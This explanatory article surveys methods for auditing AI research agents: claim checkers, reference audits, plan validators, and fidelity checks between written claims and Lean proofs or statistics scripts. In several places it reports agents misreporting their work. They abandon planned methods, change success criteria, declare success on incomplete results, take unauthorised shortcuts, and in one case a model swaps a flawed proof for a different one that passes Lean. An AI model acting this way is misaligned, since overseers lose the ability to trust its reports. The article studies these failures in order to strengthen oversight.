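Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write reports again on 61 questions. They gave the models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or both:

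| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The figures are again the share of conclusions that were materially smoothed. Telling an agent to be careful has limited effect if it hasn't seen the qualifications, and it may not report them even if it has. With both changes, the models tended to keep their main conclusion and add the limits it needed.

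Smoothing is partly a matter of opinion. Two people who scored the same 73 claims gave identical scores to 58% of them, and the AI judge matched one person's scores about as often. That person confirmed only 62% of the claims the judge had scored 3 or higher. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for counting misleading statements.

### How accurate the automatic checkers are

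The studies above rely on AI models to judge whether a source supports a claim. The standard test of this ability is LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 claims, each paired with a source text and a human verdict on whether the text supports it.

Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, breaks a claim into parts and sends two fast commercial models fixed-answer questions about each part. It also uses a third, slower model unless the first two are both confident that the text supports the claim. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it.

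The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%. In November 2026 GauntletScore scored 79.5%, a statistical tie with the best single model on the public ranking. Averaged over the benchmark's eleven datasets, it accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones.

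Suppose a report contains 100 claims and its sources support 90 of them. At these rates, the checker would accept about 74 of the 90 and wrongly flag 16. It would catch about 8 of the 10 unsupported claims and miss 2. Only a third of its roughly 24 flags would be justified, but about 3% of the claims it accepted would be unsupported, down from 10% in the whole report. A checker this accurate can reduce the work considerably if someone examines the flagged claims before deleting them.

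Accuracy also depends on the material. GauntletScore reached 91% on one dataset but only 60% on answers to expert-written questions, where all the leading systems scored about equally poorly. When the two fast models both rated a claim as supported by the source with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, but only a fifth of the claims met this condition.

The two authors founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They finalized the system before the test, ran each test claim through it once and published every verdict, so others can recalculate the score. The test is easier than real checking in one respect, because the benchmark supplies the source text, which an auditor often has to find first.

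### Invented references in published papers

Three audits have measured how many invented or invalid references get into published research:

| Papers | Number checked | Faulty references | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, 2023 to early 2026 | 2.5 million | 4,046 | 2,810 (0.11%) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 100 | 53 (1.1%) |
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 56,381 | 739 | 604 (1.1%) |

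The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the audits define a faulty reference differently.

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published the biomedical audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. A program fetched the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. If they differed in more than formatting, the team searched for the work in four databases. They counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases contained it.

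The team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabrications, or about one in 24,000. The method's precision was 91%, so a few hundred of these may be false alarms. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the weeks up to mid-February 2026. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, and each fit the topic and named real urologists as authors.

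The true number is probably higher. Practical Neurology points out that the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier and that the team estimated precision but not recall.

The timing suggests AI is involved. The increase was steepest in mid-2024, about when the first papers written with chatbots would have appeared, given the usual delay before publication. But the team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, and says changes in the database's journal coverage may have contributed. These explanations can overlap, since paper mills can use chatbots too. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a later study by the same team, acknowledges that an audit of published papers can't show which models invent references or how often.

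GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, conducted the audit of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues used the company's program to search for every reference, and staff then confirmed each flagged reference by hand. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an academic analysis of the 100 hallucinated references, counts 53 affected papers, each of which had passed review by three to five experts.

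GPTZero also counts references that alter a real paper's details, such as by adding five authors who don't exist. Its co-founder Alex Cui argues that no human would reasonably make such a mistake. The mistake is fairly good evidence that an AI model wrote the reference, but weaker evidence that the authors never read the work. The NeurIPS board said that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). GPTZero has a commercial interest in the subject, and another AI conference has already hired it to check submissions.

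Xu and colleagues' audit is the most informative about cause, because it includes papers from before chatbots were common. One paper presented at a security conference in 2022 cites a study as part of another conference's 2021 proceedings, but the researchers went through those proceedings and found no such study. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers contained an invalid reference, and in 2025 the share rose to 1.61%. At the earlier rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have been affected, but about 235 were. Even if AI caused the whole increase, more than half of the affected papers in 2025 could have ordinary explanations, such as copied errors or references to reports that aren't public. Xu and colleagues say their data don't establish the cause.

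Other evidence makes AI the most likely reason for most of the increase. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education and found 30 invented references in 14 papers, none from before 2025. At the field's main conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Experiments also show that language models invent references. *AI-assisted peer review* cites an early test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for lists of up to 30 papers in 40 areas of computer science. Between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model. The invalid share rose with the supposed year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025, probably because the models had seen little of the recent literature in training. Requests for so many references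 at once are unusual, so these rates don't show how often a normal user gets an invented one.

None of this proves that AI produced a particular reference. That would take a record of how the author wrote the paper.

Invented references often go unchecked. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they copy reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% said they don't check references thoroughly.

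### What sources cannot settle

If an agent has just measured a score of 91.4%, no publication contains that result yet. A checker that searches the web should return "unknown", but it might find an older, lower score for a similar model and wrongly treat it as a contradiction. Outside sources can only show whether a new result is surprising.

A citation check can miss conflicts between sources. *OpenFActScore* lists several assumptions behind factual precision, including that the sources don't contradict one another. If one study finds that companies misfile long messages most often and another finds the opposite, a sentence citing either study passes a citation check. The checker has to search for opposing evidence, as Singha Roy and colleagues' second agent does, and the report should describe any disagreement found.

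Counting the sources on each side of a disagreement doesn't resolve it, because the sources may not be independent. The wrong AugMix title appeared in 16 papers, all of which may have got it directly or indirectly from the same button. GauntletScore therefore counts evidence with a shared origin only once.

A source can also be wrong. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes such sources in a test of research agents. Each of its 100 tasks comes with a fixed collection of web pages. Some contain the evidence the agent needs, while others look relevant but are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate. If an agent accurately quotes an outdated page, the source is real and supports the agent's sentence, but the sentence can still be false.

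The same could happen with Okafor's study. If Okafor's software started timing the replies to long messages two days too early, the companies didn't take longer to answer them. The agent's corrected sentence would match the study exactly, and the auditor would need Okafor's data to find the error.

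## Checking a plan before it is carried out

The customer-message report ends with a proposal to train on twice as many messages, which "should bring accuracy above 93%". Only running the experiment can test this prediction. A plan relies on claims about what will be possible, what each step will lead to and whether the result will be worth the cost. An auditor can test some of these claims before the company spends anything.

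Suppose the agent turns its proposal into this plan:

1. Set aside 2,000 sorted messages for testing and keep the rest for training.
2. Train the model in 12 settings, with five repeats of each. One run takes 6 hours, and the budget is 300 hours of computing time.
3. Choose the setting that scores highest on the test messages.
4. Report that setting's accuracy on the test messages, which have had no influence on the model.

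Step 2 doesn't fit the budget. Twelve settings with five repeats each make 60 runs, which would take 360 hours at 6 hours per run. Four repeats would take 288 hours and leave enough time to replace two crashed runs.

Step 3 breaks a condition of step 4, because using the test messages to choose a setting lets them influence the model. The highest of 12 scores is also partly due to luck, so the reported accuracy would probably be too high. The agent needs a separate set of messages for choosing the setting.

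The auditor can find both faults without running the experiment. A single run would test the estimate of 6 hours per run. Even the full experiment won't show whether customers get faster answers as a result.

A reviewer can partly check in advance whether a result would be worth having. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes a research system whose agent must state which decision would change and in which direction for each possible answer to its question. The agent discards questions that fail this test, though it judges them itself. If the company would replace its keyword list at 91% just as readily as at 93%, the experiment is hard to justify.

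### How a plan validator works

A plan validator is a program that checks whether each step of a plan can be carried out and whether the plan reaches its goal. It needs a formal description of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the situation. Researchers usually write these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

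Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definitions. Let s₀ be the starting situation and a₁, …, a_T the actions. Applying action a_t in situation s_(t−1) produces the next situation:

s_t = γ(s_(t−1), a_t)

The function γ has a value only if the action's preconditions hold. A plan is executable if γ has a value for every action in turn, and valid if the last situation, s_T, also satisfies the goal.

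The agent's research plan could have this description:

| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set aside test messages | Sorted messages exist | Test messages exist and are unused |
| 2. Train 60 models | 360 hours remain | 360 fewer hours remain; trained models exist |
| 3. Choose a setting on the test messages | Trained models and test messages exist | A setting is chosen; test messages are used |
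| 4. Report test accuracy | A setting is chosen; test messages are unused | Test accuracy is reported |

The validator starts with sorted messages and a budget of 300 hours. Step 1 passes, but step 2 fails because it needs 360 hours. VAL, a widely used validator, reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions, so its first report covers the budget shortfall but not the problem with the test messages.

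The agent reduces the repeats to four and submits the plan again. Step 2 now passes and leaves 12 hours. Step 3 also passes, but it marks the test messages as used, so step 4 fails. After the agent sets aside separate messages for choosing the setting, all four steps pass and the plan reaches its goal.

This verdict is reliable only if the description is correct. If the description had left out the fact that step 3 uses up the test messages, the validator would have approved the faulty plan. The validator also doesn't check the figure of 6 hours per run. Language models can write PDDL descriptions themselves, but a description that passes every automatic check may still describe the wrong problem. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) therefore separately counts the accepted problems that match a reference version.

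### Models that propose and programs that check

Early language models rarely wrote valid plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans on a set of standard tasks were executable and reached the goal. The paper proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and separate critics decide whether to accept them.

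Hard critics check correctness, such as the order of events, the timeline and the use of resources. VAL can serve as one. Soft critics judge matters such as style and preferences, and may be language models. A controller collects the faults and sends feedback, ranging from a bare "try again" to a full list of faults, to the model that wrote the plan. The model then proposes another plan. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan.

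Any plan that passes the critics is correct according to their description of the task, but the model may never propose such a plan. With VAL as the critic, the success rate rose to 82% on block-stacking tasks within 15 rounds, and to 70% on delivery tasks. It reached only about 10% on block-stacking tasks with disguised names, because the model seldom proposed a plausible plan.

Some language models can now produce valid plans for many tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every proposed plan with VAL, a plan-validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program and none for GPT-3.5. It still solved 231 after the researchers replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings. Some of the valid plans had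 more than 200 steps. But Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the standard tasks, so a plan from a strong model still needs checking.

Some recent models gain far more from outside checking than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes a PDDL description of the task, a conventional program searches for the plan, and the model revises its description using error messages from a validator. Across four sets of planning tasks, GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49% of each set on its own and between 90% and 100% with the system. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% either way. Neither model gained much on scheduling problems, such as finding a time when several people can meet.

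A language model is a less dependable critic than a validator. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same plans three times, and the resulting success rate on one set of tasks varied by 12 percentage points. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had an AI critic review each action before an agent took it. Agents still broke a precondition in 66% of the solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. The critic saw only what the agent had already seen and couldn't inspect the current situation.

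The tests also included tasks that had no solution. The models identified these as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts and otherwise nearly always tried to proceed. An agent that does this would start a plan that needs 360 hours when only 300 are available, instead of flagging the shortfall. The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their smaller versions, so current ones may do better.

Even the newest models still fail at many planning tasks. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. It scored 81.9% on the easy ones, where people scored 99.9%. Corrêa and colleagues leave open how well models find the shortest plan or handle durations and quantities, which matter in nearly every research plan. Unlike in benchmarks, nobody can list all the effects of a research plan's steps beforehand, because the purpose of the project is to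 discover some of them.

### How well experts judge a plan by reading it

When a plan has no complete formal description, an expert usually judges the written plan instead. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how reliable such judgments are. They started with research ideas about ways of prompting language models, which experts had already rated in an earlier study. People had written some of the ideas, and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others.

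Forty-three researchers each received one idea at random from a topic they knew, without learning who had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The average ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 were:

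| | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas scored higher before the experiments and lower afterwards, but with only 43 ideas, the final difference isn't statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that experts overrated the AI plans, but weak evidence that the human plans were better.

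Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw results also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small improvements. Some AI plans had looked attractive because of steps that weren't practical. Six of them called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced them with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusion.

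Most correlations between ratings before and after the experiments were weak, so a high rating for a written plan is little evidence that the plan will turn out well. The AI ideas came from a model that is long out of date, and newer models may write plans that are better, more persuasive, or both.

### Predicting the result

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a language model reads two research ideas and predicts which one will score higher on a set of benchmarks. Standard models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. A language model might still predict results better than an expert reader, since it can draw on far more published experiments.

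Training language models on past results seems to help them predict which research ideas will succeed. According to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on comparisons between past ideas match or beat much larger general models. The training data cover only language processing and come from public leaderboards, which contain errors.

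*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports on more than 2,600 experiments in training and running AI models. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments in the same environment improved its ranking of new experiments by 0.27 in Spearman correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. When agents could run only a fixed number of experiments, the best improvement was 15.8% larger for agents given these lessons than for agents without them. Lessons from other environments added 11.6%.

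The company could use such a model to decide which of the 12 settings to train first. But a better ranking doesn't show that the best setting will pass 93%, so the company would still need to run the experiment.

### What agents do with their plans

A sound plan can still fail if the agent carrying it out departs from it. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI models write plans for four machine-learning projects and then gave the plans to Claude Code to carry out. Three of the projects failed. In one, the plan combined two existing methods, but the training run hit a time limit with 1% of the steps done. The agent then switched to a simpler, more familiar method, which removed the idea the project was meant to test. The models were from 2025, but newer ones also depart from their plans.

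In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers as conference submissions and gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

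The agent did the engineering well but managed its time poorly. In the first project, it planned to compare three methods and budgeted 42 hours for exploration. It got basic positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after 5 hours. In the second, it tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It had tested them on small or artificial datasets, yet its paper argued that no such method could work. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called this inference "a huge leap".

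In both projects, the agent left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the same budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Both agents could check their remaining time and money at any point.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments in their papers. The agents discarded attractive claims when a test contradicted them, even when the test was too small to justify doing so. Two papers are too few to establish how common the problem is. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. These limits affect the grades more than the schedules, which come from the agents' logs.

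Fujimura's system had more success with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. All five reported runs went from a plan to a finished paper whose numbers others could recompute, and AI reviewers judged the papers at or near workshop level. But this agent chose its own questions and first ran short feasibility tests on its top three candidates. This made its task easier than answering a question set by someone else, because it could pick one it was able to answer.

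### Turning a plan into something testable

An auditor can hold an agent to a plan only if the plan states what should happen. After the two repairs, the customer-message plan might look like this:

| Step | Assumption | Prediction | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: one run | The data and software work | It finishes within 6 hours | If it takes longer, recalculate the budget first |
| Training: 12 settings, four repeats | Every run uses the same training messages | The best setting beats 91.4% on the separate selection messages | Stop if no setting reaches 88.2% after one run each |
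| Final test: one evaluation | Nobody has used the test messages | Accuracy is above 93% | Test once and report the result |

The pilot and the 48 training runs take 294 hours, which fits the budget.

An auditor can look up a plan's assumptions if the plan states them. In Si and colleagues' study, stating an assumption such as "we can recruit native speakers" would have exposed a weak point before anyone rated the idea. *FARS* (2026) describes a research system that makes such checks routine. One agent finds out which models and datasets are available and then writes a plan for the experiments. A second agent compares this plan with the original proposal and sends it back for revision until it matches the proposal.

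A prediction has to name the measure in advance, or the agent can pick a favourable one later. If an agent tries five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experiments on AI agents have the same weakness as studies of people, where switching outcomes and stopping when the results looked good inflated false positives. The plasma physics agent described earlier had a declared limit, so readers could see that two of its four comparisons had missed it.

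A stopping rule should also specify how much evidence the agent needs before it drops an idea. Kirgis and colleagues tried to prevent hasty decisions by blocking the agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours. They let a second AI agent lift the block if it judged the exploration sufficient, but the main agent still settled on a direction too early. This suggests a rule is of little use if the agents can waive it.

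A pilot is a good way to check whether the software works and measure how long a run takes, but a much worse way to test whether an idea works. Suppose the pilot scores the new model on only 200 messages. If the true accuracy is 93%, the standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 200), or about 1.8 percentage points. The agent could easily measure 91% and abandon a model that meets the target. With 2,000 messages, the standard error is about 0.6 points.

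The agent or its supervisor freezes a plan by storing a dated copy before any results exist. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), for example, the researchers froze a written plan and the analysis code for each experiment and recorded a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They ran pilots first and later listed their deviations. One frozen plan named a different statistical method from the one in the frozen code, and they disclosed that they had used the code's version. Freezing doesn't guarantee that the plan and code agree, but it makes such conflicts visible. Someone other than the agent should hold a dated copy so that outsiders can rely on the hash.

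Fujimura's agent has to save each plan before running the experiments that depend on it, and an AI reviewer later checks that it did. After seeing three of the later results, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as a fifth run, which departed from the study's preregistration. Readers know this only because the paper discloses it.

Somebody then has to compare the completed work with the frozen plan, item by item. A list that the agent draws up later is not enough, as shown by the completion checker that missed four planned runs. According to *FARS*, agents may also add experiments, change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. The FARS system therefore runs the planned experiments one at a time and checks that the output of each is complete, which may partly explain why so few claims in its papers conflicted with their code. *MatHarness* (2026) describes a system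 for materials research in which a separate auditor makes the comparison during the work, checking whether the agent has taken unauthorised shortcuts or dropped tasks without saying so.

Agents are especially likely to break an experiment's rules without anyone noticing when they run short of computing time or a component is missing. The auditing system in *Beyond Execution* (2026) therefore compares the measurements, reasoning and code structure with a reference protocol.

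Some changes to a plan are reasonable. The researchers in Si and colleagues' study made about three per project, such as using a newer model or adding a stronger baseline. They had to write down each change. Si and colleagues reviewed the changes to make sure the core method stayed the same, and ended one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method.

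## When the check tests something other than the claim

A plan validator can work correctly and still approve a faulty plan if the formal description is incomplete. Any check that uses a tool can go wrong in the same way. The author makes a claim in words, somebody turns it into a checked object such as a script or a formal statement, and the tool returns a verdict on that object. Eigner and colleagues point out that this leaves a fidelity gap between the claim and the checked object, and a tool gap between the checked object and the verdict.

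A reliable tool gives the right result for its input, but that input may not match the author's claim. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. If a well-tested statistics package reports a p-value, that is the p-value for the data and the test in the script. Neither tool checks whether its input means the same thing as the author's sentence.

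### An empty theorem and a test on the wrong messages

Suppose the agent's program gives each customer message a score for each of three categories, and the scores add up to 1. The program puts the message into every category with a score of at least 0.4. The agent claims that no message can end up in two categories, but a message with scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 does.

The agent then writes a formal version for Lean. It should begin "for every message whose three scores add up to 1", but the agent mistakes the program's threshold for a condition on the message and writes "for every message whose three scores are each at least 0.4 and add up to 1". Three scores of at least 0.4 add up to at least 1.2, so no message meets both conditions.

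Lean accepts a short proof of this version. The condition implies that 1 is at least 1.2, a contradiction from which any conclusion follows. The formal theorem is true, but it applies to no message. Under the same condition, Lean would also accept a proof that every message ends up in two categories.

An auditor can expose an empty theorem, one whose conditions nothing can meet, by asking for an example that meets them. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, describes a broader search for such faults, in which one AI reviewer compares each formal statement with its source clause by clause. Another looks for loopholes in the translation and tries to use them for an easy proof or refutation of the statement.

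In statistics, an agent can run the right test on the wrong data. Suppose the agent claims that its model beats the keyword list on messages of more than 50 words. It uses McNemar's test, which suits two methods scored on the same messages. If only the model is right on b messages and only the list is right on c messages, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

| Messages | Only the model right | Only the list right | χ² | p-value |
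|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 words | 90 | 30 | 30.0 | below 0.001 |
| More than 50 words | 20 | 16 | 0.44 | about 0.5 |

These counts fit the model's overall lead of 64 messages, but nearly all of that lead comes from short messages. Because of a reversed sign, the script selects the short messages, and the package correctly reports a tiny p-value for them. The agent then writes that the model is significantly better on long messages, but the data provide no good evidence of that.

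Running the script again would give the same result, and so would a second statistics package with the same selection. Eigner and colleagues therefore accept agreement between tools as evidence about the tool gap only. They also require the tools to work on different principles, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree.

### Where OpenAI's text and Lean code differ

OpenAI has announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a paper for human readers and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the two and finds that they differ.

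One difference is in an estimate that the proof uses along the way. F is a given function, N⁻¹F is the solution of an equation with F as its input, and the subscript is the number of derivatives that the norm takes into account:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean estimate is weaker than the paper's because it requires control of one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion. The Lean proof requires the extra derivative because it uses a series whose terms shrink with the fourth power of the frequency, while the terms in the paper's series shrink with the third power.

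The paper and the Lean version also bound a pressure term differently. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space, and it is proved differently. Neither bound is simply a weaker version of the other.

Despite these differences, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the blow-up theorem is correct. They argue that Lean has not checked the written proof, and they take no position on whether that proof is correct. A mathematician who builds on the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives is using something the corresponding Lean theorem doesn't establish.

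Eigner and colleagues distinguish fidelity to a statement from fidelity to an argument. Checking whether a theorem is true requires a formal version with the same objects, conditions and conclusion. The formal proof must also follow the author's reasoning if the goal is to check whether the author's proof works.

An agent whose only goal is a proof that Lean accepts has little reason to preserve the argument it was given. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is incorrect, because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The theorem is true, but a user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof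 could easily conclude that the original proof was right.

### What the undecidability result implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI translator can be faithful on every mathematical text. Their argument begins with a textbook that defines a number that may not exist. The textbook takes a particular equation and lets n be the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

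If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so neither n nor r exists. But Lean's library function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. An agent that uses this function gets n = 0 and r = 1. Lean then accepts the identity as a true statement about the number 1, even though the textbook's statement was meaningless.

A faithful translator would have to recognise that n doesn't exist and refuse to translate. No algorithm can always do this for equations with nine or more unknowns besides n, even if it is given a solution to the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Other ambiguities are harder still, with no upper limit on their difficulty.

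This result rules out an automatic checker that always gives the right answer, but not one that is right about most statements and returns "undecided" for the rest. It covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong or impossible to check. For example, one sentence was enough to settle the case of x + y = n. The result also doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary papers, where most definitions are standard.

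Eigner and colleagues conclude from the result that a human has to stay involved. Ordinary ambiguity is a clearer reason for this. People have no general method for the hardest cases either, but an author can often say which of two readings they meant.

### Formal statements in the October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The next day it withdrew three, leaving 719, because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI promised in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, to add more Lean versions as it obtained them.

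About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to the release's documentation, as cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). For those results, the remaining question was whether the formal statements matched the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that they did.

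OpenAI acknowledges at least one difference in its documentation. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of how well reviewers match formal statements to papers, cites a manuscript that requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape made of points, edges and triangles. The Lean version leaves out the two-dimensional requirement. If a theorem is about all shapes of a certain kind, dropping a condition makes it cover more shapes. But if the theorem says that a suitable shape exists, a shape that doesn't answer the original question may satisfy the formal version.

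People make translation mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems by hand, reviewed the translations, and then used AI models to search for errors. The search found mistakes in 11 translations, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In another seven papers, the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

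Having AI models check the translations doesn't guarantee accuracy. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checks on meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta claimed in its paper to have translated 56% of its target statements, but the user couldn't find one without a fatal error.

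Checking a theorem's statement can still be manageable, because the auditor only has to read the statement and any new definitions behind it, not the formal proof. The formal statement of one OpenAI result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of that function. Leech and colleagues see little room for manipulation there. In a Lean project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 items, and a selection tool picks out 14 whose meaning needs checking. Comparing the whole written argument with the Lean proof takes far longer.

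### A procedure for auditing fidelity

Eigner and colleagues turned the problems that Bastounis and colleagues describe into a procedure for an AI auditor. The auditor sees only the original text, the agreed claims and the final checked objects, so that it doesn't simply adopt the reasoning of the agent that produced them. Four parts of the procedure matter most:

1. **Frozen claims.** The agent copies each claim word for word before any tool runs, so that it can't later replace the claim with an easier one. If the wording is ambiguous, it lists every reading.
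2. **Independent formulation.** The agent writes each tool's version from the frozen claim and never from another tool's code, which could spread one misreading to every tool.
3. **Literal back-translation.** The auditor turns each checked object back into a sentence. The empty theorem becomes "for every message whose three scores are each at least 0.4", and the condition on each score reveals the mistake. This works only if the auditor describes what the code contains, not what it was supposed to contain.
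4. **Perturbation tests.** The auditor changes one condition, constant or piece of data at a time and runs the check again. If the result stays the same although the change should matter, the check didn't use that item. For example, deleting every long message from the data file would leave the faulty McNemar test unchanged.

The auditor also searches for faults that each tool is known to allow. In Lean, code still compiles when the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a paper's central theorem can depend on such a placeholder through another theorem it uses.

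Each claim then receives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference from the claim | A Lean proof with the same statement and argument as the text |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The polynomial with corrected factors |
| Statement changed | The checked object answers a different question | The empty theorem about messages |
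| Undecided | The auditor can't establish whether the two match | "The largest value is 0.37", if 0.37 could be exact or rounded |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A correct translation of the false claim about messages |

If several verdicts apply, "statement changed" takes precedence, because a reader would otherwise mistake the result for an answer to the author's question.

A person makes decisions at four points. Before the run, they state the claims, the conditions for accepting them and any interpretation they require. After the tools have run, they review how the agent resolved ambiguities. After the audit, they decide whether to respond to each mismatch by trying again, accepting it with a label, amending the claim openly or stopping. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts and confirm a record of which decisions came from the human and which from the AI.

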